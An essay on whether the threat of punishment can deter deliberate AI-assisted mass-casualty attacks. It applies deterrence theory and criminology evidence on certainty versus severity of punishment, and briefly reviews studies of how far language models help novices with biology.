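# Can the threat of punishment deter catastrophic misuse of AI?

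## What is deterrence, and what kind of AI misuse is it meant to stop?

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making people expect bad consequences if they commit it. Criminal law relies on the prospect of prison to discourage burglars, and much of military strategy relies on the prospect of retaliation to discourage hostile governments. Now that AI systems give useful help with biology and hacking, the idea has come up again as a way to stop someone from using them to kill a great many people. If a legislature required life in prison for anyone who uses AI in a biological attack, whom would that law stop?

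The threat of punishment deters only people who would otherwise attack, who think arrest is likely enough to matter, and who mind prison more than they want the attack. Its value depends on how many such people there are. It makes no difference to most people, because they would never attack anyone. It also cannot stop someone who has not heard of it, who expects to get away, or who expects to be dead before the police arrive.

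### The basic terms

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards, such as prison. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Patrick Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates both with a parked car. The sentence for car theft is a threat of punishment, while the alarm and the empty back seat are denial. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study of denial strategies, traces the distinction to the strategist Glenn Snyder in 1961. Gary Schaub (2009), who studies coercion, fits the two into one calculation, in which an adversary compares the expected value of complying with that of defying. A threat of denial lowers the expected gains from defiance, while a threat of punishment raises the expected losses.

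Against a biological attack, denial can mean an AI model that refuses to help, a supplier that turns down an order, or a health service that contains the outbreak before it spreads. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) bases a US biosecurity programme on the capacity to withstand and recover from an attack. It also counts attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) as a deterrent. Attribution serves punishment more than denial, since nobody can punish an unknown attacker.

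Punishment can prevent crime in at least three ways. General deterrence is the effect of a threatened penalty on people at large, as when drivers who have never had a ticket slow down because they know that tickets exist. Specific deterrence is the effect on people already punished, as when a driver who has paid one fine slows down to avoid another. Incapacitation is preventing crime by locking up offenders or otherwise making them unable to offend, as when a court takes away a speeding driver's car. If a person would make an attack only once, punishment has to prevent it almost entirely through general deterrence. Specific deterrence comes too late, and so does incapacitation, unless the police arrest the attacker during preparations.

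In theory, how strongly a threat deters depends on three properties of the punishment. In *Deterrence*, a 2017 survey of the evidence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin sets them out as follows.

- Certainty is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the offender. A camera on every road makes a speeding fine more certain than a monthly patrol does.
- Severity is how heavy the penalty is: a fine of £500 against one of £50, or twenty years in prison against five.
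- Celerity is how soon the penalty follows the act. A ticket that arrives the next morning has more of it than one that arrives the next year.

The certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities. If the police catch half of all offenders and the courts convict half of those, it is one in four. Nagin points out that raising one of these probabilities does not necessarily deter as much as raising another by the same amount. Much of the evidence concerns only the first, the probability of being caught. Celerity, the speed of punishment, has been studied least, partly because it is hard to measure and partly because its effect is unclear even in theory. It is always better to put off a fine, but a person facing prison may rationally want to get it over with.

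Deterrence depends on what potential offenders believe about the risk of being caught and the penalty they would face. A hidden speed camera catches speeders but doesn't slow drivers down until they hear about it. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers, says heavier sentences deter less crime than hoped partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Potential offenders would also know little, at first, about the penalty for a new offence of AI-assisted attack.

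The view that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity is much older than the data. Cesare Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a harsh one that the offender hopes to escape. Jeremy Bentham argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that the less certain or more distant a punishment is, the heavier it must be to outweigh the profit of the crime. So for a crime that the police rarely solve, Beccaria's principle favors better detection, while Bentham's rule also allows a longer sentence as a substitute.

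Bentham also held that when a person might commit either of two offences, the punishment for the worse one should be enough to make them prefer the lesser. This is now called marginal deterrence, and a life sentence for the lesser offence can remove it. If planning an attack already carries life, the planner faces no extra prison time for carrying it out.

### Having a penalty and raising it

A penalty may deter many people even if increasing it would deter hardly anyone else. In *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, Nagin (1998) agrees with an earlier review that the criminal justice system as a whole has a very substantial deterrent effect, but warns that this conclusion is of limited use in making policy. Legislators are almost always deciding whether to add to an existing justice system, not whether to have one, so they need to know the marginal effect,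 which is the change in offending caused by a small change in an existing penalty.

Nagin explains the point with two curves, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a country would have 100 robberies a week with no penalty and has 40 with the present ten-year sentence, so the total effect of the penalty is to prevent 60. The legislature then raises the sentence to fifteen years. If the relationship is a straight line, each added year prevents six more robberies a week, and the figure falls to 10. If most of the effect came from the first few years and the curve has since flattened, the figure might fall only to 38. Both curves fit the two known points, so the legislature can't tell which one applies just from knowing that the existing penalty works. In the later survey, Nagin judges that the flattening curve is closer to the evidence for sentences that are already long.

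The imaginary law on AI-assisted attacks is a case of this kind. Mass murder already carries the gravest sentence that a country has, so most people whom the threat of life imprisonment would stop already face it. The new law's deterrent effect includes only the additional people it stops. But Nagin notes that a weak response to raising a penalty does not imply a weak response to lowering it, so a small effect from the new law would not show that existing laws against mass murder fail to deter.

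### What counts as catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of AI to help cause mass deaths or comparable destruction. The word "deliberate" excludes accidents and AI systems that cause harm in pursuit of goals nobody gave them, because the threat of prison cannot deter either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, makes a similar distinction. It puts people using AI as a tool for weapons or cyberattacks in one category of risk and the dangerous capabilities of the systems themselves in another, though it acknowledges that the two overlap.

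The same survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance of such an outcome from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years at more than 10%, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. As the survey states, that figure is an average of opinions and not a measured frequency. It also combines very different events, because a cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without killing anybody.

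Biological weapons are the main concern, because a pathogen that spreads can kill far more people than the attacker exposes directly. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, ranks them first among the new technologies it fears in its profile *Catastrophic AI misuse*. Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so their toll depends on how much the attacker makes and how well the release goes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people when it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, according to Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which also reports that the original plan could have killed hundreds or even thousands. 80,000 Hours thinks the gravest danger from large cyberattacks is indirect, because an intruder might gain access to another weapon or to the information needed to make one.

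### How far AI helps an attacker now

The evidence on whether AI helps novices with biology has shifted within a year. In the largest public trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of hands-on tasks. Some could use large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and the rest had only the internet. The models made no significant difference, and Transformer reports that only 5 to 7% of either group finished the core tasks. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the trial's transcripts to trace part of the failure to bad advice of a kind that 2026 models no longer give. On one task, 60 of the AI-assisted participants requested materials, only 29 of them then used an approach that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. Models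 already help novices much more with work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a team under Zhang (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, and better than experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The physical obstacles have weakened but remain. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that a beginner can learn basic bench skills in weeks but needs years to develop the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. British government tests found that models still had difficulty completing a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). An attacker must also make the weapon without attracting notice and then deliver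 it.

### Who might attack

Biological attacks are very rare, even though many people have training in biology. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Transformer gives the usual explanation, that few people have both the skill and the desire to carry out such an attack. AI can supply the skill to people who already have the desire, and a threat of punishment affects these people in different ways.

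Lone attackers act without an organisation. Some have no training, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has them in mind when he warns that a powerful AI lends intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". Others are insiders with expertise and a grievance. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, and Anthropic's September 2026 report, summarised in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), described five troubling cases in which the users were scientists. Whether a lone attacker is a novice or an expert, punishment can threaten only one person's life and liberty.

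Terrorist groups such as Aum Shinrikyo have more to lose because they have members, money and a cause. Their members also differ in commitment, so the threat of prison may deter a group's accountant or chemist even if it doesn't deter the leader.

States have the most resources, and no court can imprison them. Punishing a state means retaliating, imposing sanctions, or perhaps putting individual officials on trial, and the threat has to come from another state willing to act on it. 80,000 Hours expects the most capable AI to remain largely with big companies and governments, but says terrorists or rogue states might still get it by defeating a model's safeguards, stealing a model, or using open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without the developer seeing how.

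Profit-seeking criminals, such as burglars, fraudsters and gangs that extort money from hacked companies, have little reason to want mass deaths, which bring in no income. They are a useful comparison because much of what researchers know about deterrence comes from ordinary crimes such as robbery, burglary and theft. Bentham thought finely graded penalties were most likely to work on people who want money. He wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that all men calculate, and he would not exclude even madmen, but that people calculate most when money is their motive. He thought this fortunate because he believed society also had most to fear from the desire for money, an assumption that no longer looks safe when weapons can kill a million people.

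## Why might a threat that stops a burglar fail against a mass killer?

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker put Bentham's claim that all men calculate into its standard mathematical form. In Becker's model, people commit a crime if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. The model assumes that criminals have the same basic motivation as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. That assumption is reasonable for burglars but doubtful for people who want to kill thousands of strangers.

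### Becker's model

A simple version of the model has three quantities. B is what a person expects to gain from the crime, over and above the next best thing they could do. The probability of punishment is p, and S is the felt cost of the punishment if it comes. The person offends if

B > p × S

Suppose a burglary is worth £1,000 to a burglar who would pay £15,000 to avoid a prison sentence. If one burglary in ten ends in prison, the expected cost is £1,500, which is enough to deter the burglar. If only one in twenty does, the expected cost falls to £750 and the crime is worth the risk. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) compares committing a crime in this model to buying a lottery ticket.

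Because S is a felt cost, the same prison sentence can weigh more on one person than on another. Becker counts a prisoner's lost earnings plus the value the prisoner puts on lost freedom and consumption. *Optimizing Criminal Behaviour and the Disutility of Prison* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2018) estimated this cost for individual bank robbers from how long they chose to stay in the bank, since each extra minute brings in more money but raises the risk of capture. The cost varied between robbers and was higher for the more able ones. A biologist with a career may also have more to lose than an unemployed novice, though a study of bank robbers can't establish that.

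### How attitudes to risk break the tie

In the simple formula, doubling the probability of punishment, p, has the same effect as doubling its severity, S. The law professor David Crump (2018), in an article also called *Deterrence*, gives an example from the judge Richard Posner. An expected cost of $1,000 can come from a certain fine of $1,000, a one-in-ten chance of a $10,000 fine, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million fine. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* quotes the economist Gordon Tullock making the same point about prison, that a criminal should not care whether the threat is a 1-in-100 chance of one year or a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten.

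One answer is that people may care about the risk itself as well as the average sentence. Given a choice between a certain ten years in prison and a coin toss between eight years and twelve, a risk-neutral person is indifferent, a risk-averse person takes the certain ten years, and a risk-preferring person takes the coin toss. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, apply this idea to a threat that starts as a 50% chance of ten years, raising first the sentence and then the probability by a fifth.

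| How the person feels about prison | Cost of a 50% chance of 10 years | Sentence raised to 12 years | Probability raised to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral: every year costs 3 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Risk averse: the total cost is the number of years squared | 50 | 72 | 60 |
| Risk preferring: the first year costs 200 and each later year 10 | 145 | 155 | 174 |

The last row makes more sense if much of the humiliation and stigma of prison comes from going there at all, and if prisoners get used to the life. For people who experience prison this way, making punishment more certain deters better than making it more severe.

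Becker noted that judges and others with courtroom experience tend to think the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and that in this model their view implies that offenders like risk. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* disputes that inference, arguing that the greater weight of certainty in crime statistics may result from how researchers set up their equations, and that policymakers can ignore attitudes to risk. But there is another reason to expect certainty to matter more, and it applies even to someone who would find every year in prison equally unpleasant.

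### Why the later years of a sentence count for less

Most people give less weight to a cost the further off it is, which economists call discounting. Suppose each year in prison weighs 0.8 as much as the year before. The first year counts as 1, the second as 0.8 and the third as 0.64. The weight of a sentence of n years is then

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / 0.2

A ten-year sentence comes to about 4.46 first-year equivalents, a twenty-year sentence to about 4.94, and a sentence that never ended to only 5. Doubling the sentence from ten to twenty years therefore adds only 11% to its felt severity, while doubling the probability of punishment doubles the expected severity.

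Discounting future years in prison gives one reply to Tullock. At a discount rate that Polinsky and Shavell use in one of their examples, a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten years in prison is an expected punishment of only about 0.0045 years, compared with 0.01 years for a 1-in-100 chance of one year. Raising the ten-year sentence by a fifth adds about 4% to the expected punishment, while raising the probability by a fifth adds 20%.

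Delay weakens the threat for the same reason. If the ten-year sentence begins two years after the crime, its weight falls from 4.46 to about 2.86. Crump suggests dividing the expected punishment by the length of the delay, but only to show the direction of the effect.

The 0.8 figure is close to an estimate based on real prisoners. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, studied a 2006 pardon in Italy that released more than 20,000 people. Anyone convicted of a new crime would serve the pardoned part of the old sentence on top of the new one, so two people with the same original sentence could face different penalties for the same new crime because they had entered prison on different dates. Mastrobuoni and Rivers measured how reoffending fell as the added time grew, and estimated that each year carries, on average, 0.74 of the weight of the year before.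 At that rate, doubling a five-year sentence makes it feel 22% more severe, and doubling a ten-year sentence makes it feel 5% more severe. At 0.95, a more traditional figure in economics, the increases would be 77% and 60%.

The pardoned prisoners were not mass killers, and the pardon excluded terrorism. The figure was also 0.70 for drug offenders but 0.99 for the well educated, for whom the tenth year of a sentence would count almost as much as the first. Attackers with scientific training might therefore take a longer sentence more seriously than a typical burglar does. But only 3% of the sample had completed secondary school, so the estimate for educated offenders probably rests on few people.

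Discounting also weakens an argument for long sentences from Becker's own model. Police are expensive, so a government can save money by catching fewer people and punishing them more harshly. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of replacing a 30% chance of four years in prison with a 24% chance of five. The expected time in prison stays at 1.2 years, so a risk-neutral person who doesn't discount finds the two threats equally bad. If that person instead gives each year 0.8 times the weight of the year before, the second threat is about 9% weaker. The loss of deterrence grows as sentences get longer, so the swap works worst for crimes that already carry decades in prison.

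### Four offenders

The model is most useful for finding where a threat fails. The following numbers are invented and are all in first-year equivalents, so a benefit of 2 means the person would accept two years in prison, each as bad as the first, to commit the crime.

| Offender | Benefit (B) | Probability of punishment (p) | Felt cost (S) | Expected cost (p × S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
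| Burglar | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 (two years) | 0.18 | Stays at home |
| Ransomware criminal | 2 | 0.001 | 4.46 (ten years) | 0.0045 | Offends |
| Attacker who expects to die | 10 | 0.05 | 5 (life) | 0.25 | Offends |
| Attacker who wants a trial | 1 | 0.9 | −1 (life, minus the value of the platform) | −0.9 | Offends |

Raising either the chance of prison or the length of the sentence strengthens the threat to a burglar. A one-in-ten chance of prison is plausible for an ordinary crime. In the Italian data, the police identified a suspect in 23% of crimes on average, and not every suspect goes to prison. Doubling the probability would raise the expected punishment from 0.18 to 0.36. Doubling the sentence to four years would raise it to about 0.30, which is not much lower, because discounting reduces short sentences only a little.

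A ransomware criminal, who locks a company's files and demands payment to release them, wants money just as the burglar does, but faces a different probability of punishment, p. If this person lives in a country that refuses to extradite hackers, perhaps only one attack in a thousand leads to prison. The expected punishment from a ten-year sentence is then equivalent to less than two days in prison, and a life sentence would add only a few hours. For a ten-year sentence to match the gain from the crime, p would have to reach about 45%. A government that wants to deter this person needs to make arrests, because new sentencing laws are close to useless without them.

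Police may be certain to identify an attacker who expects to die, but they can punish only one who survives. In the example, the attacker has a one-in-twenty chance of surviving to serve a life sentence. Raising that chance would help deter someone who dreads being taken alive, but not this attacker, whose benefit of 10 from the attack outweighs even a certain life sentence. The threat is stronger before the attack, when an arrest would mean years in prison and no attack.

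The attacker who wants a trial expects to survive and doesn't mind being caught, because a courtroom offers an audience. In the example, the attacker values that audience at 6, while life in prison is a loss of 5. S is therefore negative, and every increase in p makes the attack more attractive. Without the audience, the expected loss would be 4.5 and the same person would not attack. A court could do more to deter this attacker by limiting publicity than by lengthening the sentence.

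Real attackers won't fit neatly into one row. Someone may expect to escape, be willing to die if that fails, and look forward to the publicity either way. But the rows need different remedies, and a longer prison sentence is a poor one for any of the last three.

### The ceiling on severity

A thief who steals more can get a longer sentence, up to a maximum, but a killer reaches the maximum after very few murders. If a court gives life for one murder, it can give nothing heavier for a million, except death in countries that have the death penalty. Fines don't solve the problem, because no individual could pay for more than a small fraction of the damage.

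Governments could in principle go further and threaten to torture attackers or punish their families, but many rule this out on moral grounds. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* claims that the United States could deter terrorist networks, but only with a harshness that American humanity and idealism don't permit. Even if that were true of networks, the same harshness might not deter a lone attacker with no one to protect.

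The probability of punishment is also capped, at 1. Under the discounting used above, the expected penalty from a prison sentence therefore can't exceed 5, however many people die.

To deter an attacker, a threat has to outweigh what the attacker hopes to gain, but it doesn't have to match what the victims would lose. A 50% chance of life in prison would stop someone with a mild wish to attack, worth 2 on the scale above, whether the weapon would kill ten people or ten million. The ceiling becomes a serious problem when the attacker's benefit rises with the number of deaths, because larger attacks then become steadily more attractive while the threat stays the same.

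George Stigler, Becker's colleague at Chicago, worked out how this affects an offender who is choosing how much harm to do. Becker's model raises the question of why, if heavy penalties are cheap, the state should not impose the maximum for every crime. Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) answers with Bentham's idea of marginal deterrence, which is that penalties must rise with the harm done if they are to deter offenders from doing more. If the state executes people for both minor assault and murder, someone who has already committed an assault risks no further punishment by killing. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000.

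His rule is that as a crime gets bigger, the expected punishment must rise at least as fast as the offender's expected gain. A legislature can roughly follow this rule for theft. It can't keep raising the sentence for mass killing, because once an attacker has killed enough people to get life in prison, even a hundred thousand more deaths add nothing to it.

A larger attack can still raise the probability of capture. Stigler expected the state to pursue major crimes more tenaciously, and thought that with enough money few crimes by sane people could escape detection. Suppose the police would catch someone who commits a small attack 60% of the time and someone who commits a huge one 90% of the time. With a life sentence in both cases, the expected punishment is 50% higher for the huge attack, which gives the attacker some reason to prefer the smaller one. That reason disappears if the attacker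 expects certain capture either way. If killing the witnesses makes capture less likely, the attacker could even have a reason to prefer the larger attack.

Stigler adds that punishing innocent people also weakens deterrence, because it reduces what a person gains by obeying the law. If the police would imprison one in ten innocent people who fit a suspicious profile, and half of the guilty, offending raises the risk of prison by 40 percentage points instead of 50. An overeager search for bioterrorists among biologists would weaken deterrence in this way, as well as being unfair.

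### Are such attackers irrational?

One objection is that none of this arithmetic applies to people who want to commit mass murder, because they aren't rational. Robert Trager's *Deterring Terrorism* lists this among the main arguments against trying to deter terrorists, separately from the argument that many of them are so motivated that they are willing to die. The two arguments are different because a person can plan an attack rationally and still value its success more than their own life.

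Becker's model requires less rationality than the objection implies. He writes that it does not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation" or the other caricatures of economic theory. Durlauf and Nagin say the essential claim is that crime is a choice, and that much of the criticism is about how particular versions of the model describe that choice. A threat can have some effect as long as people become less likely to do something when the consequences for them are worse, even if they weigh those consequences badly.

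Many attackers are probably rational enough to respond to risks and obstacles. Someone who hides purchases from the police, or passes over a guarded target for an unguarded one, is responding in this way. But this behavior is limited evidence that punishment deters them, because a person who avoids the police may fear prison or may only fear being stopped before the attack. An attacker who prepares carefully but takes no care about what happens afterwards is rational but indifferent to the penalty.

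Some people fall outside the model in a stronger sense. Someone with a delusion of being invisible to the police would act as if p were zero, whatever its real value. Raising the real value would not deter them, though it would still help the police catch them. Such severe mental illness may also make it harder to carry out a long, technical project, so it is unclear how many capable attackers have it.

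A better criticism of the model is that it can explain any outcome. If an attacker gives up, we can say that the expected punishment outweighed the benefit, and if the attacker goes ahead, that it didn't. We can't predict either outcome unless we know B and S from some other source. For burglary, researchers can estimate the value of the loot and see how offenders respond to different sentences. They have no comparable way to measure how much an attacker values revenge, religious duty or the destruction of a city. So a government can use the model to identify which part of a threat has failed, but not to estimate how many people are in each row of the table.

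Becker himself seems to have thought that the most dangerous enemies were largely immune to deterrence. *Posner and Becker on Preventive War* (2004), a hostile blog post about an essay he had written that week, reports his reasons. Some enemies were too dispersed to retaliate against, some were unaware of the threat or did not believe it, and others did not care about the consequences. The first two groups correspond to a low real or perceived p, and the last to a low S. Becker proposed acting on intentions before an attack, much as the criminal law does when it punishes conspiracy. The blogger thought the comparison was facile as a justification for war, and worried that it would license attacks on the vaguest hint of intent.

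## What does criminology find about certainty and severity?

In Becker's model, making punishment more likely and making it more severe are two ways to strengthen the same threat. Criminologists have tried since the 1960s to measure which one real offenders respond to, and most of the evidence favors Beccaria's view that certainty matters more. Nagin narrows that view, reading the research as evidence that the certainty of apprehension deters crime and that the severity of the punishment matters much less.

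A law that requires prison for everyone convicted of a crime makes punishment more certain, but nearly all the good evidence on certainty concerns the risk of being caught. Nagin points out that this evidence does not show that such laws deter. The finding that certainty deters therefore doesn't support a mandatory life sentence for AI-assisted attacks.

Arrest may matter so much partly because it does harm beyond the sentence itself. A teacher arrested for theft may lose their job, their friends and their family's respect, even if the court imposes only a fine. These losses depend more on getting caught than on the length of the sentence. Criminologists call their deterrent effect the fear of arrest.

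### Why the early studies could not settle the question

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers mostly compared American states. They measured certainty as prison admissions per reported crime and severity as the median time prisoners served, then checked whether stricter states had less crime.

Suppose one state imprisons burglars for two years and its neighbor imprisons them for four, and the neighbor has fewer burglaries. The longer sentence may deter burglars, but it also keeps each one who is caught off the streets for twice as long, which reduces burglary even if nobody is deterred. We therefore can't tell from the crime rate alone whether the difference comes from deterrence or incapacitation.

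Nagin thinks a more fundamental problem is that crime also affects punishment. If a crime wave fills the prisons and judges respond with shorter sentences, light punishment will look like a cause of crime. If the crime wave instead frightens legislators into passing longer sentences, heavy punishment will look like the cause. Either pattern could appear in the data even if no offender had considered the penalty.

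New studies in the 1990s followed states over time, but most of them related crime to the number of prisoners per head, which legislatures don't set directly. A state can have 1,000 prisoners by sending 1,000 people a year to prison for one year each, or 100 people a year for ten years each. The first policy relies on certainty and the second on severity, but both produce the same prison population, so these studies could not show which one deterred crime.

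Better studies look for cases where the threatened penalty rose for some people but not for similar people, for reasons unrelated to how much crime either group was committing.

### What happens when penalties get heavier

Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. Two of them found that the threat worked, and three found no effect.

The largest effect came from a randomized trial on people who owed court-ordered fines. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski tested several ways of getting them to pay, and the imminent threat of jail worked very well, even when the stay would be short. They called the result "the miracle of the cells". Jail was almost certain for those who still didn't pay, so the trial supports the view that certainty deters. But Nagin notes that the certain consequence also had to be unpleasant, though not severe.

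Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction can bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people who had two strikes with people who had one strike and had been tried for a second, but were convicted of a lesser offence. The two groups were similar in age, race and time spent in prison. Only those with two strikes risked the longer sentence for their next serious conviction, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower. The law therefore had a deterrent effect, but Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit of the crimes avoided.

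Project Exile, in Richmond, Virginia, moved gun cases against people with felony records into federal courts, where sentences were far longer. Raphael and Ludwig compared Richmond's adult homicide arrests with its juvenile ones, and its gun homicide rate with those of cities that had followed similar trends. They found no sign that the longer sentences deterred anyone.

The other two studies used the sharp rise in penalties when a young person legally becomes an adult. If severity deters, offending should fall abruptly at that birthday. Lee and McCrary looked for such a fall in individual crime histories from Florida, where the age is 18, and found one so small that it could easily have been chance. Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young people. When young men reached the age of majority, their estimates of the chance of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points,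 but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

These results are why Nagin prefers the flattening curve of crime against sentence length to the straight line. The fine trial suggests that the curve drops steeply at first, between no jail and a few days in jail. Three strikes, Project Exile and the adult courts suggest that it is nearly flat for longer sentences. However, the curve combines results from very different people, and its steep part rests on a trial about paying debts, not committing crimes. The flat part has better support, and it is the part that matters for a crime that already carries life in prison.

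### What happens when there are more police

Crime has risen in several places when policing fell for reasons unrelated to crime. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud, which patrols do little to prevent, changed less. In Cincinnati, officers made fewer arrests for minor offences after a police shooting led to riots and a federal investigation in 2001, and crime increased substantially. Studies of the state police in New Jersey and Oregon also found that crime rose when police presence and activity fell.

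Terrorism alerts allow a test of the opposite case, in which police presence increases. Klick and Tabarrok studied crime around the National Mall in Washington between March 2002 and July 2003, when the government raised its alert level from yellow to orange four times. Police presence reportedly increased by about half during the alerts, and crime fell by a statistically significant amount. The government raised the alert level for reasons unrelated to local crime, so the fall is hard to explain except as an effect of the extra police.

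Where officers go also matters, because crime is very concentrated. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at a random set of these "hot spots", and total crime calls there fell by 6% to 13% compared with the other hot spots. In a later review of hot-spots policing, seven of nine evaluations found significant reductions in crime. The review found no evidence that much crime moved to nearby streets, and in some cases crime fell there too.

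In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) review two decades of economics research and reach a similar judgment. They find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive lawful jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment.

But the evidence on police is narrower than the word "certainty" implies. Nagin thinks police deter crime mostly by acting as sentinels, whose presence prevents a crime from starting, rather than by catching people afterwards. Studies found that responding faster to emergency calls didn't increase arrests, perhaps because most people call long after the offender has left. Better detective work probably doesn't raise the risk of capture much either.

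This makes it harder to apply the policing evidence to catastrophic misuse of AI. A robber can see an officer standing outside a bank, but someone planning an attack at home with a chatbot sees no one. That person's risk of capture depends mostly on detectives, and the evidence that detectives deter crime is much weaker. The officer outside the bank also makes a robbery more likely to fail, so part of what researchers count as fear of being caught may be deterrence by denial.

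Some police forces have warned offenders in person. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, officers called gang members to meetings and told them that any serious violence would lead to every available legal penalty for the whole gang, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. Other cities copied the approach. Early reports described very large effects, but later evaluations of the version in High Point, North Carolina, found much more modest ones. The method also depends on knowing whom to warn, and the police seldom know who might attempt a mass killing.

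### Evidence that longer sentences deter

The strongest challenge to Nagin's position comes from the Italian pardon of 2006, which Mastrobuoni and Rivers used to estimate how prisoners discount future years. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova had already used it in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (2009) to test whether the threat of extra prison time reduced reoffending at all.

Among people with the same original sentence, the pardoned time varied largely by chance, from one month to nearly three years. They would have to serve that time only if they committed another crime within five years and received a new sentence of more than two years. Drago and colleagues tracked 20,950 of the released people over seven months. Of those with less pardoned time than was typical for their sentence, 12.9% went back to prison on a new charge, compared with 10.2% of those with more.

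On average, each extra month of threatened prison reduced the chance of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points. Drago and colleagues took the expected sentence for a new crime to be about 53 months, so one more month lengthened it by about 1.9%. The average reoffending rate was 11.5%, so a drop of 0.16 points is a fall of about 1.4%. Dividing 1.4 by 1.9 gives roughly 0.74, so a sentence 10% longer would reduce reoffending over seven months by about 7%. Over a full year, they estimate a reduction of between 4% and 5%.

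This large effect contradicts the idea that severity never matters. But every extra month of threatened prison was also a month that the person had not served, so the estimate combines the effect of the threat with the effect of serving less time. Drago and colleagues assume that time served makes no difference to reoffending. If prison makes people slightly more likely to reoffend, as Nagin thinks possible, some of the improvement came from releasing them earlier. If prison reforms people, as a study in the US state of Georgia found, the threat had a larger effect than estimated.

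The effect also seems to fade for serious offenders. Among people whose original sentence was longer than 69 months, each extra month reduced reoffending by only about 0.06 points, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. Drago and colleagues suggest that the more dangerous prisoners were not deterred. Discounting could also explain it, because someone who expects a long new sentence may care little about a few more months at the end.

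Drago and colleagues describe other research that found people respond to severity. Kessler and Levitt looked at crime rates right after California added years to the sentences for certain crimes. Any immediate fall had to come from deterrence, because the extra years could not yet have kept anyone in prison who would otherwise have been free. Some crime rates fell by 4%. Levitt also found that young people responded to the harsher adult courts at least as much as adults respond to punishment, which conflicts with the later result from Florida.

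The pardon did not make Italy safer overall. Buonanno and Raphael estimated that each year a prisoner served prevented 14 to 18 crimes, mostly thefts and robberies. The threat of returning to prison deterred some of the people released, but keeping them locked up had stopped more of them from committing crimes.

The people in the fine trial, the three-strikes study and the pardon study had already been through court and faced a specific penalty, which may be why they responded. A first-time attacker would face only a general law.

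### A prompt penalty and a fatal one

If certainty and speed matter more than severity, small penalties that arrive quickly and without fail should reduce crime. Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, tried this in 2004 with people on probation. In his programme, HOPE, probationers phoned a hotline every weekday morning to learn whether they had to take a drug test that day. Those who failed a test went straight to jail, often saw a judge within hours, and served a short sentence.

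In the first randomized trial, according to Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE*, police arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes over a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. Drug tests came back positive 13% of the time in the HOPE group and 46% in the ordinary probation group, and courts sentenced the HOPE group to about half as many days in prison.

The larger trial that followed did not reproduce this. In *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned just over 1,500 probationers in four places to HOPE or to ordinary probation. The programme's implementation was rated very good to excellent, but it did not significantly reduce arrests, except for drug arrests in one place. A separate trial in Delaware had similar results.

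Poor execution therefore probably doesn't explain the failure. A better explanation may be that HOPE made punishment certain for a failed drug test or a missed appointment but did little to change the chance of getting caught for a burglary. That would fit Nagin's claim, but it wouldn't explain the success in Hawaii. The failure still shows that a quick and certain penalty doesn't deter everywhere, even among people who have heard the threat from a judge.

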